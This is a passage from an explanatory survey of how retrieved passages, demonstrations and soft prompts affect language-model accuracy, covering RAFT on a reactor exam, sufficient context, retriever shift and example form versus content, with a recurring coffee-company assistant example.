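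The coffee company would also want to know whether a model that learns to handle passages about one subject can handle passages about another. Yoran and colleagues trained on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested on two other benchmarks, with one demonstration in the prompt. With the top search result, mixed training raised the score from 57.4 to 64.7 on Bamboogle, whose questions also require several facts. On Fermi, a set of estimation problems, the score fell from 31.3 to 29.2, little more than the variation between training runs. The results show that the skill can transfer, but the test sets, with only 120 and 286 questions, are too small to show how reliably.

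### The reactor operator examination

All of these models date from 2023, and developers have since had time to include documents in their instruction-tuning data. Hwang and colleagues tested Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, on 697 multiple-choice questions from 14 papers of a US exam on the fundamentals of reactor operation. The document store held seven volumes of US Department of Energy handbooks.

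They also fine-tuned the model on 3,577 other questions from the examination's question banks, with worked answers written by a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They trained one version on the questions and answers alone, and the others with retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. RAFT adds retrieved passages, some of them distracting, to the training prompts so that the model learns to use the relevant passages and ignore the rest.

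Hwang and colleagues used the four chunks that BM25 ranked highest in their RAFT prompts and didn't deliberately add distractors. The chunks appeared under the same heading and in the same position as in the test, so the layout matched closely. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the handbooks split into overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters or into sections.

| Fine-tuning | No retrieval | Fixed-length chunks | Section chunks |
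|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 62.3 | 64.6 |
| Questions alone | 75.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Questions with chunks (RAFT) | Not tested | 77.5 | 75.5 |

RAFT, which fine-tunes a model with retrieved chunks in the prompt, scored 2.2 to 2.3 points lower than the model fine-tuned without them. If unfamiliar chunks did serious harm, RAFT should have scored higher. The best result, which met the 80% pass mark on 8 of the 14 papers, came from a model that trained without chunks and used them only in the test.

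According to Hwang and colleagues, the most likely explanation is a flaw in the RAFT training data. Gemini wrote the worked answers using handbook passages found by a different search method, so an answer could rely on a fact that was missing from the chunks in the prompt. Such examples would teach the model to make claims that its passages don't support. Comparing the two sets of passages would show how often this happened, but the researchers haven't yet done this.

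Length may also have contributed. Training examples were limited to 2,048 tokens, and the retrieved text alone could run to 7,000 characters, or very roughly 1,750 tokens, so the ends of some worked answers may have been cut off. Truncation should mainly have affected section chunks, because four fixed-length chunks total only about 4,000 characters, but the deficit was almost the same for both chunk types.

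The difference could also be chance, since it amounts to 15 or 16 questions out of 697 and each model comes from a single training run. RAFT did worse for both types of reactor and both kinds of chunk. Hwang and colleagues count these as four results against RAFT, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if they were independent. The results are not independent, because the same model trained without chunks appears in all four comparisons and each RAFT model appears in two. The experiment is better evidence that training with chunks was unnecessary for this model than that it was harmful.

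Gemma gained 10 to 13 points from retrieval before this fine-tuning, so it could already use handbook passages. Google may have included prompts with documents in its training, in which case the block was only slightly unfamiliar.

Fixed-length chunks added 10.3 points before the model was fine-tuned on questions alone, but only 4.2 points afterwards. Hwang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already taught the model some of what the handbooks contain. Fine-tuning might instead have made the model less used to prompts with passages. RAFT should have prevented that, so its lower scores favour the first explanation, but the flaw in its training data makes this weak evidence.

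For the original model, retrieval helped only where the passages could contain something relevant. Fixed-length chunks raised accuracy from 47.2% to 62.2% on questions without pictures, but lowered it from 71.3% to 62.5% on the 136 questions with a diagram or graph. The software passed on only the handbooks' text, so the chunks added no visual information. Section chunks left accuracy on the diagram and graph questions unchanged, which suggests that the drop depends on what the retrieved text contains as well as on its presence.

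### When the passages don't contain the answer

The store may not have the answer. If the company hasn't uploaded the manual for its newest vacuum cleaner, the search will still return the best-scoring pages, perhaps from the manual for an older one. Those pages look relevant but don't contain the answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sufficient context from relevant context. Passages are sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory don't qualify. If a customer asks how long the warranty lasts and the page gives different periods for two models, the context is insufficient unless something shows which model the customer owns.

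Sufficient context can still be wrong. A page from last year's policy that lists a two-year warranty is sufficient by this definition, because the definition doesn't use the correct answer. Sufficiency can therefore be checked while a system is in use, before anyone knows the correct answer. When judging sufficiency, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

Joren and colleagues examined questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, and found that 55.4% had insufficient context, even though the passages come with the benchmark.

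Passages also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

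Making the assistant decline whenever the context is insufficient would lose many good answers, because the stronger models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they already knew the answer or guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, and sometimes the passage supplied one missing fact and they knew the rest.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and declined to answer when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions answered. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, since the model still gave wrong answers more often than it declined.

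### When the search itself is out of distribution

A retriever is usually a trained model too, so its training data may not cover the subjects people ask about. When Lin, Chen and colleagues tuned their retriever only on question-answering and dialogue data, the language model's score with the retrieved chunks fell from 41.5 to 36.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 63.7 to 56.7 on a task of filling in missing facts about people and things. The score rose from 54.1 to 64.6 on a task of linking names to encyclopedia entries. Tuning on a mixture with 95% ordinary text avoided both losses but removed most of the gain.

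*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically how the benefit of retrieval depends on the retriever. It starts with an upper bound on a system's error rate, calculated from a calibration set of questions with known answers. If the coffee assistant answered 50 of 500 calibration questions wrongly, the bound at 90% confidence would be about 13%. The basic version of the bound holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so a bound calculated from questions about coffee machines may not hold for questions about vacuum cleaners.

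They then prove that retrieval lowers this bound if the language model and the retriever are both good enough. For the retriever, this means giving relevant items higher scores than irrelevant ones on average:

E[s(x, x⁺) − s(x, x⁻)] > 0

Here s is the retriever's similarity score, x is the query, x⁺ is a relevant item and x⁻ is an irrelevant one. The difference also must not vary too much from query to query. Kang and colleagues extend the result to limited changes in the distribution of questions.

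If the retriever can't connect a new product line's terms to the right pages, the condition may fail. The theorem then no longer guarantees a benefit, although it doesn't show that retrieval would do harm. The proof also assumes a single-layer transformer and a store of worked examples instead of documents, so it explains why retriever quality matters but doesn't predict the size of the effect for a real assistant.

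Retrievers can also have a format mismatch. Many recent embedding models are instruction-tuned and take a short instruction along with the text, such as "Find the manual page that answers this question". Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six of these models on 11 datasets, three of which measure retrieval. Three language models each wrote 15 instructions for every dataset, and removing near-duplicates left 38 to 45 per dataset.

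The standard deviation of a model's scores across instructions was typically 2–6% of the average, but it reached 30–45% for some combinations of model and dataset. Trying a handful of instructions could improve a score by up to 10 points. For Qwen3's embedding model on one retrieval dataset, the published score was near the top of the range, so a developer who used a different instruction would probably get a lower score.

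Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also report that any of the six models could rank first if it was given its best instructions and all the others were given their worst. When the others kept their default instructions, the changes in rank were smaller, with one model rising from fifth to third. The models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the study didn't measure how the choice of instruction affects the answers a language model gives from the retrieved text. The coffee company could test this by keeping its customers' questions and its manuals the same and changing only the retriever's instruction.

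### Facts without the skill to use them

Even a correct and sufficient retrieved page can't replace a skill that the model lacks. If a customer asks how long a vacuum cleaner will run, the manual may give the battery's capacity and the motor's power, but the model still has to be able to calculate the running time from them.

The Fermi problems in Yoran and colleagues' tests are an extreme case because no page is likely to have the answers. One asks how many high fives the basketball player LeBron James has given or received, so a model has to break the problem into quantities it can look up or estimate. Llama-2-13B scored 27.7 on these problems without retrieval and 27.4 with the top search result, whereas the same kind of search raised its score on 2WikiMQA from 32.0 to 56.0.

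Poor passages can also disrupt how the model breaks a question into smaller ones. On StrategyQA, when a low-ranked passage led the model to a wrong answer, 77% of the errors were in the smaller questions it generated. On 2WikiMQA, where the original question already makes the steps clear, 68% were in the answers to the smaller questions.

The reactor examination also suggests that facts alone weren't enough. Handbook passages raised Gemma's accuracy by at most 12.6 points, while fine-tuning on worked answers raised it by 23.7 points without retrieval. Hwang and colleagues had removed pages of exercises from the handbooks, so the passages explained the theory but rarely showed how to apply it to a problem.

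Part of the advantage of fine-tuning may come from training questions that resemble the test questions. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies of the test questions from the training set, but they looked for close variants only for the 124 test questions that had no exact copy in the question banks. They found a fairly similar training question for 93 of them. Leaving those 93 out barely changed the best model's accuracy, but the other test questions could have close variants too.

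## What retrieved examples and learned prompts supply

The coffee company's software could retrieve an old enquiry about a leak instead of a manual page, and put it in the prompt with the reply that solved it. Such a demonstration can help with both content and format, and a rise in accuracy doesn't show which one helped.

### Removing parts of a demonstration

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that demonstrations supply: the correct label for each input (the input-label mapping), the kind of text the inputs contain, the set of possible labels, and the "format", in which a label follows each input. This sense of "format" is narrower than prompt format.

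They put 16 demonstrations before each question and tested six models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Five of the models were only pretrained. The sixth, MetaICL, was also trained on prompts that contain demonstrations, so it is the closest of the six to an instruction-tuned model.

The experiments tested each model with two methods of choosing a label. The direct method picks the label with the highest probability given the input, p(y | x), and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable, p(x | y).

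| What the demonstrations supply | How the researchers removed it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label for each input | Random labels from the right set | Fell by 0–5 points |
| Typical inputs | Random sentences from an outside collection | Fell by 3–16 points, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Set of possible labels | Random English words as labels | Fell by 5–16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method |
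| A label after each input | Only the inputs, or only the labels | Close to or below the score without demonstrations |

MetaICL, used with the direct method, benefits from demonstrations that supply little more than format. When Min and colleagues gave it random sentences paired with random labels from the correct set, it kept 95% of the benefit of real demonstrations on classification and 82% on multiple choice. It did significantly worse when given only a list of labels. The sentences were unrelated to the task, so they probably helped by completing the pattern of an input followed by a label.

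GPT-J, a pretrained model, depended more than MetaICL on the content of demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions with the direct method, it did worse with demonstrations containing unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations. Training on prompts with demonstrations may have taught MetaICL to rely on the demonstrations' form.

### When correct labels matter

The small average effect of random labels hides larger ones. On one dataset of financial phrases, they cost GPT-J nearly 14 points.

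Random labels also differ from labels that are always wrong. In a two-label task, about half of random labels are right, so the demonstrations show no consistent rule. If every label is wrong, they show the opposite rule, and a model that learned it would choose the wrong label. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when all the labels were wrong but still did better than without demonstrations, so it seems to have relied partly on the labels and partly on what it already knew. Min and colleagues also cite a later study (Kim et al., 2022) in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores.

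A model could learn most of these tasks, such as recognising a positive review, from ordinary text. The coffee company's internal fault codes are different, because nothing in pretraining would link a leak to code 17. Min and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may not be enough to teach such a task.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, studied four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-13B-chat. Min and colleagues had compared only the probabilities of permitted labels, so their models couldn't reply with anything else. Long and colleagues let the models write their answers, then divided the gain from five demonstrations into three parts:

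- **Label set:** The model stops giving answers outside the permitted set. For example, *ZeroTuning* (2025) reports that models sometimes answer "neutral" when the only options are "positive" and "negative".
- **Label form:** The model stops writing a permitted answer in a way that the marking program can't recognise, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment".
- **Discrimination:** The model chooses the right label more often when its answer was already readable.

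Suppose the coffee assistant has to sort 200 enquiries into "repair" and "advice". Without demonstrations, it answers "unsure" to 30 and "needs repairing" to 20, and the marking program rejects all 50 answers. With demonstrations, the program can read every answer, and the assistant correctly labels 20 of the 30 enquiries it had marked "unsure" and 18 of the 20 it had marked "needs repairing". Among the other 150, 12 answers change from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by (20 + 18 + 12 − 10) / 200, or 20 percentage points. Of these, 10 come from the label set, 9 from label form and 1 from discrimination.

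With randomly chosen demonstrations, the label set and label form accounted for much of the real gain too. They helped every model on every dataset, whereas discrimination got worse for at least one model on each dataset. A detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels worked about as well as demonstrations. Wrong labels reduced discrimination but had almost no effect on the gains from label set and label form, which helps explain why they lowered overall performance so little.

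This method may understate how much examples improve discrimination. If an answer changes from "unsure" to a correct "repair", the method attributes the whole gain to the label set, even if an example helped the model recognise that the machine needed a repair.

When Long and colleagues retrieved the examples most similar to the input instead of choosing them at random, discrimination improved markedly. The models' answers closely followed the labels of the retrieved examples, and the most common label among them was often correct. A model could therefore do well just by copying the majority label.

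### Retrieving a soft prompt

A store can also hold soft prompts, which contain no readable facts or examples. Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, developed a method called RoSPr (retrieval of soft prompts) for T0-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. **Train the soft prompts.** Take the 230 templates from 29 of T0's training datasets and train a separate soft prompt for each, using up to 5,000 examples and leaving the model's weights unchanged.
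2. **Build the store.** Convert 100 training inputs for each soft prompt into vectors with a small encoder. Store each vector with its soft prompt.
3. **Search.** Take a random sample of inputs from the new task, convert them into vectors and find the nearest stored inputs for each.
4. **Choose.** Count how often each soft prompt turns up among the results, and put the most frequent one before every input in the new task.

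For a template h, an input x and an answer y, the first step finds the soft prompt E that maximises

p(h(y) | E, h(x))

over the training examples. T0 never saw the soft prompts during its own training, but this step fits each one to the finished model. The search needs inputs from the new task but no answers.

RoSPr raised T0-3B's mean accuracy over 11 datasets from 51.22% to 53.24%. The gain was 7 points on RTE but less than half a point on HellaSwag, and accuracy fell slightly on one dataset. Always choosing the best retrieved candidate would have raised the mean to 55.60%, but this requires knowing the test answers. RoSPr achieved a little under half of that gain.

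The soft prompt didn't make T0 less sensitive to wording. The average standard deviation across test templates was 3.62 points both with and without it. Blending several retrieved soft prompts, weighted by how often each was retrieved, reduced the deviation to 3.30 without lowering accuracy.

### Why a matching answer format mattered more than a matching task

Ye and colleagues then examined what makes a soft prompt useful for a new task. They looked at the answer-choice format, or how the prompt presents the options. For example, asking whether a film review is good or bad uses a different format from asking whether it is positive or negative.

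One experiment used three target datasets: RTE, COPA (which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event) and WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). For each target, the researchers picked the training dataset that most often supplied the best soft prompt and compared two soft prompts trained on it, one with the target's answer-choice format and one with a different format. The soft prompt with the matching format did significantly better on all three targets.

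Ye and colleagues also varied the task in another experiment. Because RTE and WiC both had yes-or-no answers, they tried soft prompts from paraphrase detection, sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, each with and without a yes-or-no format. The yes-or-no version was better for all three source tasks. Yes-or-no sentiment classification gave the best results, although the other two source tasks have more in common with RTE and WiC.

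Accuracy also depended more on the number of templates in the store than on the number of datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that extra templates add new answer formats, while extra datasets of the same type mostly repeat existing ones. Task type still had some effect. The best soft prompts for sentence completion, for example, often came from multiple-choice questions.

Ye and colleagues also compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a matching format can't have helped by preventing unreadable replies. The soft prompt must have changed which permitted answer was most probable. It might have corrected a general bias towards "yes" or "no", but a version of RoSPr that favoured soft prompts with little such bias raised mean accuracy by only 0.14 points.

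The 2022 analysis covers one small model and very few target datasets. If its result held for the coffee company, a soft prompt trained on yes-or-no questions about coffee machines could help with yes-or-no questions about vacuum cleaners, but it still couldn't supply the instructions for replacing a belt.

### Examples for an unfamiliar subject

Examples can also help with an unfamiliar subject, as long as they are close enough to the question. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, using medical images on which Google's Gemini often did little better than guessing. Each prompt contained a labelled example from the same field but usually from another source, such as a different hospital. The table gives accuracy in per cent with one example.

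| Choice of example | Breast tumours | Skin diseases | Chest X-rays | Types of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 54.2 | 32.6 | 13.3 | 52.8 |
| Random | 53.9 | 25.7 | 9.0 | 44.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 | 51.7 |
| Nearest neighbour, retrained encoder | 62.8 | 40.9 | 13.4 | 54.2 |

The nearest neighbour is the example whose image vector is most similar to the test image's. Using it helped with breast tumours but gave worse results than using no example on the other three datasets.

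The encoder, the model that produces the vectors, was trained on general images and can barely tell the medical classes apart. Two tissue samples might have similar vectors because they have the same colouring, even if only one contains a tumour. The retrieved label then suggests the wrong answer. A text retriever could make the same mistake by matching an enquiry about a vacuum cleaner that "leaks dust" to an old one about a coffee machine that leaks water.

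Zhou and colleagues retrained the encoder with a classification loss and a contrastive loss similar to CoIN's. The contrastive loss trains the encoder to give images with the same diagnosis similar representations, even when they come from different hospitals. Retrieving examples with this encoder gave the best accuracy on all four datasets, although for chest X-rays it was barely more accurate than using no example.

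The gain may come largely from the labels on the retrieved examples. An encoder that separates the diagnoses will usually retrieve an example with the correct diagnosis, which Gemini can copy. A similarly trained encoder, used alone as a classifier, was only 1.4 to 6.4 points less accurate than Gemini with its best number of examples (from one to seven). Swapping the labels would show how much Gemini relied on them.

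Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, found a similar limit with questions about everyday images. The examples most similar to the question worked better than random ones when they came from the same dataset as the question, but worse when they came from another dataset. The models in this test, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, sometimes copied an example's answer. OpenFlamingo also lost marks for correct answers of the wrong length, so familiar examples helped partly by showing the expected form.

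Huang and colleagues then tested newer models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Examples with only an answer don't match that training, so the researchers added generated reasoning in the form each model had learned. With eight examples from a set of science questions, this raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-CoT, from 84.8% to 90.5%. But the model scored 92.8% with just one example in the matching form, so matching the form reduced the harm from extra examples without removing it. The added reasoning also contains information, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, although the quality of the reasoning made little difference overall.

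Researchers still dispute whether image-and-text models learn from the pictures in their examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues that some apparent successes come from shortcuts, such as learning to reverse the labels or to answer "I don't know".

### Worked examples for recent language models

Worked examples seem to have become less useful for mathematics as models have improved. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box.

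Cheng and colleagues found that prompts without examples did best on GSM8K once they corrected the marking program. Examples had at first seemed to help because the program took the last number in each response as the answer, and without examples that was often not the number the model had boxed as its answer. Eight retrieved examples were usually no better than none, whichever of several retrieval methods they used. Examples with better solutions, written by the stronger models Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, made little difference.

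After the correction, examples still significantly improved the accuracy of two weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B, probably by showing reasoning steps that these models couldn't reliably produce alone.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, and they support this by showing that replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" usually did little harm. But their comparison of individual errors on GSM8K suggests otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without examples, another 92 wrong only without them, and another 91 wrong only with them. The examples changed whether 183 answers were correct, but accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

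Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, can do worse with examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrieved problems similar to each test question, with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, to use as examples. They tested five models on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond. Every model did worse with examples, and the losses grew with the number of examples. A single example lowered AIME accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%.

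Two of the models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning can't explain their losses. They may still have been unused to seeing another problem and its solution before the question. Wang, Liang and colleagues attribute the losses to the examples' content. In one case, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model copied a step that applied only to the example. In another, it failed to adapt a useful method.

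One remedy is to have the model compare the example problem with the new one and write down which methods carry over, then solve the new one without seeing the example's solution. This raised GPT-4.1's AIME accuracy from 34% to 48%. The model also does more work before answering, so the gain doesn't come from the example alone.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning models. Adding either worked examples or the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved accuracy in 72% of their comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, and one example usually worked better than several. With five examples, a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 improved from 10% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME.

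However, the scores without examples are suspiciously low. A 1.5-billion-parameter version solved only 5.7% of GSM8K's school problems. On the AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model questioned or checked its work an average of 414 times per problem without examples, compared with fewer than 3 times with them. The examples may have helped mainly by stopping this repeated checking. On GSM8K, the sentence asking for reasoning was enough to raise the same model's accuracy from 82.7% to 92.0%, while five examples raised it to only 83.2%. On the AIME, the sentence brought accuracy to only 13.3%, so the examples did something there that the sentence didn't.

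### A control for form and content

To find out why examples help, a tester can vary their form and content separately. For a customer's question about a leaking coffee machine, the coffee company could prepare four sets of examples:

- **Right form, related content:** old enquiries about leaks in the web form, with replies in the required layout.
- **Right form, unrelated content:** questions to a library about lost cards, with the same three-line layout and the same form of reply.
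- **Other form, related content:** the enquiries about leaks rewritten as loose paragraphs, with the same facts.
- **Other form, unrelated content:** the library questions rewritten in the same way.

The company would test these on the same customer questions, along with a prompt that has no examples. Suppose accuracy is 60% without examples and as follows with them:

| Accuracy, % (invented) | Unrelated content | Related content |
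|---|---|---|
| Other form | 61 | 66 |
| Right form | 75 | 80 |

The right form adds 14 points whether or not the content is related, and related content adds 5 points in either form. The company could get most of the benefit from a few fixed examples in the right form, without searching for new ones each time. If the 75 and 66 were swapped, the company would do better to improve the search.

All four sets should have the same number of examples and similar lengths. The company should mark each reply twice, once for people and once for the software, because examples may improve only the second score. Another test would keep the related enquiries but swap their replies. If accuracy stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using the information in the replies.

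The same design could help explain why, on the medical calculations, a single demonstration narrowed the gap between the tuned and base versions of one model but widened it for others.
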